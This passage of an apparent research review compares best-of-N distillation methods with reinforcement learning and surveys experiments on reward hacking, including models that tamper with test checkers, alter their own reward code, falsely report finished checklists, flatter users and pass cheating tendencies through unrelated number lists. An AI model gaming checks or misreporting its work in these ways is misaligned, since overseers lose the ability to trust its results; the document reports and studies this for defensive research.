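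Gui and colleagues say both losses have the same target, the best-of-n policy, but the contrastive loss matches it only on average. At n = 2, the policy with the lowest contrastive loss makes the top-ranked answer 2.31 times as likely and the bottom one 0.31 times as likely, while best-of-2 multiplies their probabilities by 2 and 0. The two policies are similar, but the contrastive one can amplify a rare exploit slightly more than best-of-2, which never more than doubles an answer's probability.

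Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning can also teach a model more from the winning answers. Mukobi and colleagues did this with SuperHF, training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by sampling 16 answers at a time and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring one. When they started from a version already trained to follow instructions, the student scored higher than their best-of-16 baseline. This was possible because the effect of selection compounds over the rounds.

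### Proxy reward for each nat of drift

Sessa and colleagues tested this compounding on XSum. They ran BOND with a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16, and an iterative version that imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 from an anchor they updated every 1,000 steps. The fixed runs stopped improving, starting with the smallest N, while the iterative runs kept gaining proxy reward. At the same KL divergence, the two kinds of run did about equally well, as the mathematics predicts if each new round only raises the effective N.

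Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND, the version whose anchor moves slowly, and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO. They ran REINFORCE at four KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND earned more proxy reward than any REINFORCE run at the same KL divergence.

The KL divergence rose linearly during J-BOND training. Sessa and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength in advance. But for perfect copies of best-of-N, each equal increase in KL divergence multiplies N by about the same factor. A run that kept matching best-of-N up to 10 nats would be imitating best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues searched that far with real best-of-N, and the gold scores for their small proxies had fallen by then. A developer who saw only a steady curve of proxy reward would not be able to detect such a fall.

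Part of J-BOND's advantage may come from its moving-average anchor rather than from best-of-N. When Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor with a copy of the student updated every 50 steps, the reward rose just as fast but the KL divergence was noticeably higher. The REINFORCE runs used a fixed reference model instead of a moving average, so comparing them with J-BOND does not isolate the effect of imitating best-of-N winners.

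Amini and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they used PPO for both the ordinary reward and the log-quantile reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a classifier's probability of positive sentiment as the reward. They trained models at many strengths of regularisation and found the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence.

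| Method | Share of the frontier, win rate against KL | Share of the frontier, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with the ordinary reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Changing the reward helped, although these shares do not measure the size of the lead. Best-of-N still did better than any trained model. Variational best-of-N trains by policy gradient, so the result supports ranking answers rather than abandoning reinforcement learning. The researchers measured quality only with the classifier, so reviews that it wrongly scored highly would have counted as improvements.

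Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, each trained on the original preference data and, separately, on the best and worst of eight samples. They did not include a reinforcement learning baseline. To reach a similar win rate, DPO and IPO drifted much further from the reference model and in some cases nearly doubled the average length of replies. BoNBoN's replies stayed much closer in length to the reference model's.

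This result concerns side effects more than reward hacking. Best-of-8 barely changed the length of the answers, so the reward model did not favour longer ones. The contrastive training methods caused the extra length, and the imitation loss largely prevented it. If the reward model had favoured long answers, the selected answers would have been longer too, and the student would have learned to imitate their length.

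### How SuperHF measured hacking

Mukobi and colleagues set out to measure reward hacking. They had seen models repeat the same apologies, add irrelevant platitudes to every answer, and claim to belong to a technology company's support team. They treated this loss of variety as a symptom of hacking and measured it with METEOR, a score for comparing machine translations with reference texts. They averaged the METEOR scores over pairs of answers from the same test dataset. A high average meant that the model gave similar answers throughout the dataset.

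SuperHF's loss combines imitation of the filtered answers with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filtered}}\,\|\,\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Without the penalty, repeatedly imitating winners produced the highest rewards but made the model's answers very similar to one another. With $\beta=0.35$, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity stayed almost the same as in the original LLaMA model. The low hacking score is therefore mostly due to the penalty.

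The direction of the KL penalty matters too. Suppose the reference model starts half its answers in one style and half in another, and training pushes the first style to 99.9%. SuperHF's penalty is then 2.8 nats, and it would keep growing if the second style became rarer. The usual RLHF penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is about 0.7 nats and could not exceed that in this example. SuperHF's penalty is therefore particularly good at preventing the kind of failure the METEOR score detects.

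The similarity score misses other kinds of reward hacking. A model that invented a different detail in every summary could have low similarity and still mislead readers. The score can also rise without hacking, for example if a model words its appropriate refusals the same way each time. The main experiments on this trade-off compared SuperHF runs with different KL penalties, not SuperHF with RLHF at the same reward, so they support the KL penalty more than the switch to imitation.

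In RAFT, Dong and colleagues optionally subtract a KL penalty from each candidate's score before choosing the best one. If every candidate opens with the same overused apology, the penalty lowers all their scores by about the same amount and may not change the winner. SuperHF's penalty acts on the student directly, so it can still counteract the overuse.

For their language experiments, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the preferred answers from hh-rlhf and then used a 3-billion-parameter reward model that predicted 75.5% of the held-out human choices. They report that RAFT improved both the reward and other automated metrics. This suggests raising the reward did not make everything else worse, but it does not show which method leads to less reward hacking at equal reward.

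### True reward at the same proxy reward

The main comparisons for BOND, BoNBoN, variational best-of-N and SuperHF do not settle whether a distilled model has higher true reward than one trained with reinforcement learning at the same proxy reward. Some measured only the proxy, and the rest compared models optimised by different amounts.

The BoNBoN experiments could not have detected reward hacking, because Gui and colleagues used the same reward model to rank the training samples and to judge the results. They treated this existing model as the ground truth, so the proxy and the true reward were identical by design. One of their sample answers hints at what this evaluation could miss. When asked for Valentine's Day pranks, the BoNBoN model replied that pranks are usually negative or destructive and suggested romantic activities instead. A user might consider that unhelpful, even if the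 reward model scored it higher than other answers.

Amini and colleagues came closer in their experiment on Reddit summaries. They trained against a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and used a 6.9-billion-parameter one only for evaluation. They set N to 100 for variational best-of-N and the KL coefficient to 0.05 for ordinary PPO, and tested both at four sampling temperatures. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more often.

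Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two did about equally well at 0.75 and 1. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the distribution that the student was trained to match, so the advantage appeared only when a lower temperature changed that distribution. Tests on posts about topics absent from training mostly showed no significant difference.

The larger reward model gives an independent check only if its errors differ from the smaller model's. Both models were trained for the same summarisation task, so they are likely to share errors. In one published example, the poster says that she enjoys staying at home with her boyfriend and that they are tired after work. The table shows the evaluator's scores for four summaries of the post.

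| Source of the summary | Main content | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Stuck in a rut and needs advice | 3.08 |
| PPO | Needs inspiration to break out of a rut | 4.59 |
| Variational best-of-N | Happy together but regularly bored after work | 6.79 |
| Best-of-N | Both work full time and have become boring | 9.18 |

The post does not say that the couple are bored after work or that they both work full time. The two highest-scoring summaries contain more correct information than the others, which may justify their higher scores, but the evaluator still ranked summaries with unsupported details first. Amini and colleagues did not match the methods on the 2.8-billion-parameter model's score, so a higher evaluation score might just reflect more effective optimisation.

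Evidence other than reward model scores supports J-BOND. For Gemma 7B, the researchers had Gemini compare each student's answers with those of Mistral and Mixtral, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). They also ran four standard tests with known answers.

| Measure | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B, version 1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B, version 2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
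| Gemini's score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 53.3% | 54.1% |

Gemini's preferences were nearly equal, but the gains on GPQA and GSM8K are large enough to matter and suggest that J-BOND did not lose these abilities as it reached a higher proxy reward. However, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each method, which can hide overoptimisation later in training. They did not match the checkpoints on proxy reward, and the mathematics tests reveal little about flattery or invented details.

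SuperHF provides the most favourable evidence for imitation. Mukobi and colleagues trained one reward model on half of their preference data and a second, for testing, on the other half. The two models scored answers very similarly, so the second could not reveal errors they shared. The researchers therefore also asked GPT-4 to choose between answers from eight models in 640 comparisons.

Starting from the instruction-tuned model, imitation with SuperHF earned a higher proxy reward on the test set than RLHF, and the highest overall rating from GPT-4. SuperHF also improved calibration, meaning how closely the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right. The squared calibration error fell from 0.0081 to 0.0050 under SuperHF but rose to 0.0102 under RLHF.

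But the starting model mattered as much as the method. SuperHF also did worse with GPT-4 as the judge when it started from plain LLaMA, as did both RLHF models. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that all three may have overoptimised the training reward. GPT-4's choices were also inconsistent, since it preferred the best SuperHF model to Alpaca, Alpaca to a model fine-tuned on human-preferred answers, and that model to SuperHF. The RLHF baseline had needed months of tuning, so some of its poor results could be due to the difficulty of running PPO rather than the reward it was maximising.

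### Errors that imitation adds

A student that copies best-of-N imperfectly has optimised less, but whether this makes it safer depends on how it falls short. In the earlier example with sound, poor, and polished but wrong answers, a student might learn to behave like best-of-16 on half of its prompts and like the reference model on the rest.

| Student | Polished but wrong | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
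|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of best-of-3 | 27% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-16 on half the prompts | 46% | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The two students have the same proxy reward, but the second has little more than half the true reward. It shows the worst effects of strong selection on some prompts and no improvement on others. If it had moved evenly towards best-of-16 on every prompt, for example by multiplying each answer's probability by the square root of the correct factor, it would behave like best-of-8.5 when no answers tie. Comparing students only by their average KL divergence or average score could hide this difference.

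Distillation can also fail when the teacher has no reward model. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, studied this with three language models. An oracle stood in for the ideal distribution, a teacher learned from the oracle, and a student learned from the teacher. The researchers could then measure whether the student was approaching the oracle or only the teacher.

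When the student trained on a fixed set of texts, it eventually began to move away from the oracle while still moving closer to the teacher. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. Generating fresh texts during training largely prevented it, which they attribute mainly to the diversity of the data.

A fixed set of best-of-N winners creates a similar risk. In the three-answer example, the winner of best-of-4 is wrong 34% of the time. If a student trains repeatedly on one stored winner per prompt, it may memorise that answer and so be wrong every time on about a third of the prompts, even though best-of-4 would usually give a right answer if it sampled again. Sampling new winners during training would correct this, because most of them would be right. The overall share of wrong answers would still be at least 34%, because that error comes from the reward model.

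BoNBoN trains on stored samples, while BOND, RAFT and SuperHF generate new ones during training, so those three should be less prone to this kind of memorisation. But RAFT and SuperHF draw their new samples from the student as it changes, which compounds the selection and increases the risk of over-optimising the reward.

A related method, on-policy distillation, could fail in a different way. The student generates its own text, and the teacher's probability for each token provides the training signal. This signal can favour repetition, because language models often assign high probability to another repetition once a phrase has repeated several times, even if they would rarely start repeating it themselves.

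Suppose the student writes 50 ordinary tokens, where its disagreement with the teacher averages 0.2 nats, and then 450 repeated tokens, where the disagreement averages only 0.01 nats. The average over the whole text falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 nats, so a loss that averages over tokens improves even though the answer becomes useless.

Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners does not reward the student in this way, because the student learns from complete answers that the reward model selected, and a repetitive answer will usually lose to a better one. The backward loss in BOND and variational best-of-N trains on the student's own text, but the reward model still scores the whole answer. Repetition is a danger for these methods mainly when the reward model scores it too highly, and further rounds of training would then make it more common.

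## Experiments on tasks that can be cheated

The distillation experiments rarely measured true reward, because the real quality of a summary or a chat reply is hard to score. Some researchers instead give a model tasks whose grader has a known flaw. For example, a program might pass its tests because it works or because it interferes with them, and the researchers can tell which. They fine-tune the model on answers that the grader accepts, then count how often it cheats.

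### Expert iteration when cheating pays

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, tested whether a model that learns to game some graders will also game others. They built eight sets of simple text tasks. In the four training sets, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's opinion or factual mistake, by sharing someone's false belief about a scene, or by choosing whichever answer the grader had said would earn the most points. The four held-out sets tested for more serious cheating, such as choosing bad code that passes faulty tests or hiding an email that complains about the model's conduct.

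The researchers first taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason in a scratchpad that the grader ignored. In each of 15 rounds, they sampled five answers to each of 400 training prompts and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. Afterwards, the model cheated 2.6 times as often on the held-out sets. The increase ranged from one percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the code task.

A rise on the training sets would be expected, because selection compounds over the rounds. But compounding alone cannot explain the rise on the held-out sets, because selection never acted on them. After training, the model reasoned more often in its scratchpads about what the user believed and how the grader would judge its answer, which may explain the held-out rise. The researchers think selection reinforced habits of reasoning that earn reward on many flawed tasks.

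Some of the rise might come from fine-tuning itself. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on GPT-4's answers, or put those answers in its prompt, even honest examples increased cheating in most settings. Cheating examples increased it further, to between 1.3 and 2 times the best baseline.

Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of selection. They collected GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers to opinion questions, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unselected answers. The copy trained on agreeing answers earned more reward from the flawed graders on six of the eight sets. It also did worse than both the other copy and the original model on questions that rewarded honesty. Both copies were trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers, so the difference between them came from how those answers were selected.

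Ways to cheat were easy to find in these tasks. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tried expert iteration on tasks where cheats were harder to find. They adapted five tasks from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), which found that models trained on mild forms of gaming could go on to tamper with their own reward. The model trains on four of the tasks in turn. The fifth, used only for testing, lets it alter the code that computes its reward.

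McKee-Reid and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 2.2 million output tokens per run. On each task, they kept the answers that passed a reward threshold, fine-tuned the model on them once, and moved to the next task. They stopped if fewer than ten answers passed. In three of the six runs, the model had one attempt at each prompt. In the other three, it had up to five attempts and could see its earlier scores and reflect on how to improve them. The table shows how many answers passed in each run.

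| Task and the behaviour it rewarded | One attempt, three runs | Several attempts with reflection, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's philosophical views | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overpraising poor poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Falsely reporting a finished checklist, version 1 | Stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Falsely reporting a finished checklist, version 2 | Stopped, stopped, 342 | 78, 144, stopped |

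Two of the single-attempt runs ended early because the model produced too little cheating to imitate. Before training, GPT-4o-mini did not cheat in 10,240 attempts at either checklist task, so its true cheating rate was probably below 0.03%. At that rate, best-of-16 would have returned a cheating answer less than 0.5% of the time.

The third single-attempt run went differently. The model, already fine-tuned on the first two tasks, produced 19 cheating answers to version 1 of the checklist task within a budget of 1.5 million tokens. After fine-tuning on those 19, it produced 342 on version 2 with only 100,000 tokens. The two versions differ only in how they present the checklist, so the model did not have to generalise far. Still, one round of fine-tuning on 19 examples seems to have turned cheating from very rare to common.

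Reflection removed much of the protection that best-of-N gets when exploits are rare. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini falsely reported a finished checklist in 2% of 512 conversations when it could reflect on its scores, and the rate reached 97% among three stronger models. In two of the three reflection runs, the fine-tuned model occasionally altered its reward code, which never happened in the single-attempt runs. Both kinds of run trained the model by imitation, but best-of-N's cap on rare exploits depends on independent samples, and reflection let the model revise each answer in light of its score.

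These tasks rewarded only cheating, so every response selected for high reward had cheated. McKee-Reid and colleagues report that Denison and colleagues also tried a version that rewarded helpful and honest behaviour, with qualitatively similar results.

### One round of imitation against more reinforcement learning

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts contained a disguised hint to the answer. The model could follow the hint and write plausible reasoning around it.

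They took a checkpoint from before cheating had taken over, sampled answers to the training problems, and kept those with a correct final result. They then fine-tuned on a random subset of these answers and compared this with letting the reinforcement learning run continue. The fine-tuning is close to one round of best-of-N distillation, except that it keeps any accepted answer instead of the best of several. To measure true accuracy, they counted an answer as correct only if the model still got it right when the hint was wrong.

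| Training | Mathematics, score with hint | Mathematics, true accuracy | Programming, score with hint | Programming, true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 42.0% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 19.6% |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 5.7% | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Imitation of accepted answers | 45.8% | 32.0% | 54.6% | 15.9% |
| Imitation after screening with TRACE | 47.1% | 35.0% | 67.2% | 15.4% |
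| Imitation after screening with GRIFT | 45.7% | 37.1% | 32.8% | 23.3% |

In mathematics, continued reinforcement learning destroyed most of the model's real ability, while imitation slightly improved it. But reinforcement learning raised the model's score with hints much more, so it had optimised harder. A fair test of the weak form of the claim would compare the methods at the same score.

The programming results count against the weak form. Imitation lowered true accuracy by 3.7 points while raising the score with hints by 5.1, whereas reinforcement learning lowered true accuracy by 3.4 points while raising the score with hints by 32.4. Imitation therefore lost more true accuracy for each point of proxy reward gained. It also widened the gap between the score with hints and true accuracy from 29.9 to 38.7 points, which suggests that copying accepted answers taught the model to rely more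 on the hint. In mathematics the gap grew by only 2.3 points, which could be chance.

The researchers also used a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess the right letter. Imitation raised test accuracy from 45.6% to 48.3%, whereas continued reinforcement learning lowered it to 44.3%. Imitation did better on two of the three tasks, but wherever the researchers measured the score with hints, imitation had reached a lower level of optimisation.

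### A few cheating examples in the training data

Developers often fine-tune a model by imitation before reinforcement learning, so cheating that seems negligible after fine-tuning may matter later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced cheating from the first stage to the second. Their task is to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its solution and the file that checks it, so it can pass by solving the problem or by tampering with the check. The researchers can verify the arithmetic exactly, but training rewards any solution that passes the check and adds a small reward for correct formatting.

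When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models, only two learned to cheat. They then collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, cheated, even though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned the models that had not learned to cheat on this set and repeated the reinforcement learning.

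Right after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated, as expected if they had copied the data faithfully. During reinforcement learning, cheating rose sharply in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' earlier training may explain why Llama 3.1 8B rarely cheated.

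A further test used sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, to check whether the resistant models had seen too few examples. Llama 3.2 3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three sets, so its earlier resistance had a limit. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at around half with the other two. The test did not include Llama 3.1 8B, so that model might also cheat if given more examples of cheating.

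Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, had then cheated on about 60% of problems. Its lower rate here suggests that the honest 95% of the examples reduced cheating somewhat, perhaps because a model that can solve the problems has less need to cheat. The examples also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, cheated almost exclusively by tampering with the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, when trained by reinforcement learning alone, always cheated by changing the problem into one it could solve.

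In this experiment, imitation reproduced a small amount of cheating, while reinforcement learning multiplied it. This fits the view that imitation is the safer step. But best-of-N distillation can also multiply cheating, because a large N gives a model many chances to cheat on hard problems, as o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find a real solution.

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, each answer has a 60% chance of solving it honestly and a 1% chance of cheating successfully. On a hard one, honest attempts always fail, but the chance of cheating is still 1%. With one answer per problem, about 3% of the accepted answers are cheats. With 64 answers per problem and one accepted answer chosen at random for each, the share rises to 33%, because 64 attempts produce at least one successful cheat on nearly half of the hard problems. A developer who increases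 N to get training examples for hard problems could, in a single round, exceed the proportions of cheats that Khalifa and colleagues tested.

The learned cheating also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and used GPT-5 nano to judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were tailored to them. The share judged to be tailored rose from 4% before any training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. These figures are approximate because the judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

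Other researchers have found that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour. As Khalifa and colleagues describe, Taylor and colleagues built the dataset for *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) mostly from deliberate cheating examples. Models that learned to cheat on its harmless tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Imitation alone was enough to cause this when most of the examples showed cheating, but a set of best-of-N winners would usually contain far fewer such examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

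### Removing the cheating before imitation

If developers can recognise cheating, they can remove it from the training data. Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating solution from o4-mini's data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other remedy they tried.

That is strong evidence for filtering, but their filter checked the arithmetic exactly. A developer who could check the real task that way would not need the flawed grader. Khalifa and colleagues point out that training by imitation requires running the check only once, on a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning would require it for every new answer. Careful checking is therefore more practical with imitation.

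Their less resource-intensive alternative was to detect tampering during reinforcement learning and reduce the reward for it. This also kept cheating below 20% while the model continued to improve, and in Qwen2.5-7B it reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Instructions not to tamper with the tests suppressed cheating faster but harmed real performance, and with the stricter wording the model stopped solving any problems.

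Wang, Pham and colleagues developed GRIFT, a filter for cases where the answer and its written reasoning both look sound. It calculates how training on each answer would change a small set of added parameters, then sorts the answers into two clusters by those changes. A strong language model inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which contains the cheating. The researchers compared GRIFT with TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give an accepted answer.

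In mathematics, 88% of the answers that GRIFT kept were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE. Training on GRIFT's selection gave the highest true accuracy on both tasks (see the table of results). In programming, it also reduced the score with hints to well below the starting level, so the model relied on hints less. Training on TRACE's selection raised that score by 17.7 points and lowered true accuracy. A weak filter can leave reward hacking in place, and GRIFT itself becomes less accurate once more than 90% of the answers are cheats.

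In 2025, another group of researchers tested whether training on a perfectly filtered set could still make a model cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with a faulty test that an honest solution would fail. In a system prompt (an instruction placed before the problem), they urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant not solving the problem properly, and it cheated 28% of the time. For each problem, they sampled ten answers and selected an honest one. They then screened the selections with an AI judge and checked many by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.

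They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these solutions with the system prompt still in place, and another with it removed. The copy trained with the prompt cheated less than before on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained without it cheated significantly more than the original model, even though it was trained only on honest solutions.

The researchers attributed the cheating to the reasoning that came before the code. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out a wrong test in 20%. The prompt had encouraged such reasoning, but the copy was trained without seeing the prompt, so it learned to think about the tests unasked. This sometimes led it to cheat.

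They also suspected that the solutions carried a hidden signal that only a copy of GPT-4o-mini could pick up, so they trained three other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it, so such a signal cannot be the whole explanation.

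Readers of the experiment proposed other explanations. One recognised the method as a way to build a prompt's effects into a model's weights, and argued that every answer written under the prompt carries some of its influence, whatever the outcome. Another thought training would change the model's reasoning more than its final answers, because its reasoning habits were weaker, and that the answers would then shift to match the new reasoning. This could explain why the models that already cheated most became more honest.

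A third reader suspected that the filter had kept mainly problems that offered little chance to cheat, so the model learned from examples that discussed cheating only where it was impractical. The researchers replied that ten samples usually included an honest answer, even for problems where cheating was tempting. Several readers suggested training on the code without the reasoning, and one predicted that most of the effect would then disappear.

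In ordinary best-of-N distillation, developers normally train on the same prompt they used for sampling, so the copy that kept the prompt is the closer match. Its cheating fell, which is a point in favour of filtering. The copy trained without the prompt is a warning for developers who sample under a special instruction and then drop it, and for any method that selects samples by their final answers alone but also trains on the reasoning.

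Reversing this mismatch between prompts can help. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes sampling answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training on them as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. This prevented models from learning to tailor code to incorrect tests, overwrite the code that evaluates them, or be sycophantic, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded these behaviours.

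### Cheating that passes through unrelated text

A filter can remove only what it detects, and some traits pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tendency to cheat can spread this way.

The teacher was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model playing chess against an engine it could beat only by cheating. The researchers altered the model's internal activations until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, and it won 90.6% of its games. They also had the altered teacher continue short lists of numbers. They kept 100,000 continuations that contained only numbers and separators, and trained three fresh copies of the original model on them.

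Although the copies had seen nothing about chess or cheating, they tried to cheat in 112 of 192 games (58.3%), compared with 10.9% for the original model. Copies trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3% of games. Neither the content of the training text nor training on numbers in general can therefore explain the difference.

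The set-up limits what the result implies for best-of-N distillation, because the copies learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. In another experiment from the same paper, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Passing on this habit through plain text took a dataset 50 times larger than passing it on through probabilities. But text was enough for a skill that the model already partly had. After training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher good at counting letters, a model's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%.

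The effect also seems to require a teacher and student built from the same base model. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen letter-counter's answers did not become more accurate. Best-of-N distillation usually meets this condition, since the student starts as a copy of the model that wrote the answers. In a single round this is harmless, because the student already has all the reference model's traits.

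The risk is greater when the answers come from a model that training has already changed. Suppose a developer finds that a model has learned to cheat after several rounds of expert iteration, discards its cheating answers, and trains a fresh copy of the reference model on the rest. The remaining answers could still pass on the tendency to cheat. Sampling new answers from the original reference model would be safer, although nobody has yet compared the two options with best-of-N winners.

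### How a planted flaw differs from a learned reward

The models in the fine-tuning experiments were mostly small or old by current standards, and bigger ones may respond differently. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that more capable models discovered how to cheat in fewer attempts, so experiments with weak models could understate how much cheating would turn up in best-of-N sampling with a large N. But a more capable model can also solve more problems honestly, so there are fewer cases where only a cheat passes.

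Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also rewarded cheating on between half and all of their training prompts, far more than they would expect in real training. If only 2% of prompts can be cheated and a developer keeps the top-scoring response to each prompt, at most 2% of the training set can be cheats. That limits how much cheating a single round of imitation can teach directly. But 2% is still more than the 1.2% that led two of Khalifa and colleagues' models to cheat almost constantly after reinforcement learning.

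Most importantly, these graders were not learned from human preferences. Many of them only pass or fail an answer, so a successful cheat gets the same score as a successful honest solution. A reward model can give those two answers different scores, and may rank the cheat higher. In the example with easy and hard problems, a grader that scored cheats slightly higher than honest solutions would select a cheat for 47% of the easy problems instead of 1.6%. Cheats would then make up 64% of the training set instead of 33%. A pass-or-fail grader can therefore make imitation look safer than it would be under a reward model that ranks cheats above honest work.

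The difference can also work the other way. A program that tampers with its tests gets full marks, so one lucky sample is enough for it to be selected. Reward models more often have diffuse biases, such as a preference for length or agreement, and best-of-N with a small N exploits these only slightly. The sycophancy experiments come closest to the errors of real preference data, and there too, keeping the answers that agreed with the user was enough to make the model less honest on other tasks.

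## What deployed models show

Released models are trained on real preference data, and on far more of it than most experiments use, so they could show whether imitation avoids reward hacking in practice. But developers publish only part of what they do, and most combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Lost variety without PPO

OpenAI trained its 2022 model text-davinci-002 almost purely by imitation, fine-tuning it on highly rated samples without using PPO. Users noticed that it kept giving the same few answers. When they asked for a random number, for example, it favoured 97. Many blamed RLHF and learned only later how OpenAI had trained the model.

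Selection alone does not easily explain this behaviour. Suppose the original model answers 97 in 3% of cases and raters like every number equally. Filtering by rating then leaves the share at 3%, and a student that copied the filtered samples perfectly would also answer 97 in 3% of cases. So either the raters preferred 97, which seems unlikely, or the student copied the samples badly.

Forum users suggested that OpenAI may have made too many passes over the same data, or that fine-tuning a model on its own rated outputs may have worked much like a step of reinforcement learning. The second explanation fits the formal link that Qin and Springenberg describe between the two. OpenAI released too few details to settle the question.

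The episode shows that a model can lose variety without PPO. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because nobody showed that the repeated answers earned higher ratings than other answers would have.

### Llama 2-Chat before and after PPO

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simplest form of best-of-N distillation, and drew each round's answers from the newest model. After that, it also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

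The researchers call both methods reinforcement learning. They describe rejection sampling as broader because it samples many answers to each prompt, and PPO as deeper because it samples only one, but from a policy that already reflects the previous update. They add that repeated rounds of rejection sampling reduce this difference. When describing the two algorithms, they don't say why they added PPO, though a deeper search would be a natural reason.

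With ten samples per prompt, four rounds of perfect distillation against an unchanged reward model would equal best-of-10,000, or about 8.2 nats. Meta kept changing the reward model, so this equivalence does not strictly apply. To keep the reward model accurate, Meta collected new comparisons each week, using the latest models before each new round of tuning. It eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own.

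Even so, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on only 63.2% of Meta's test pairs. Agreement depended heavily on how clear the choice was:

| Raters' verdict on the preferred answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Best-of-N therefore removes plainly bad answers fairly reliably but is much less reliable at choosing among good ones. This fits Meta's observation that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive versions. Part of the disagreement on close pairs is noise in the raters' choices.

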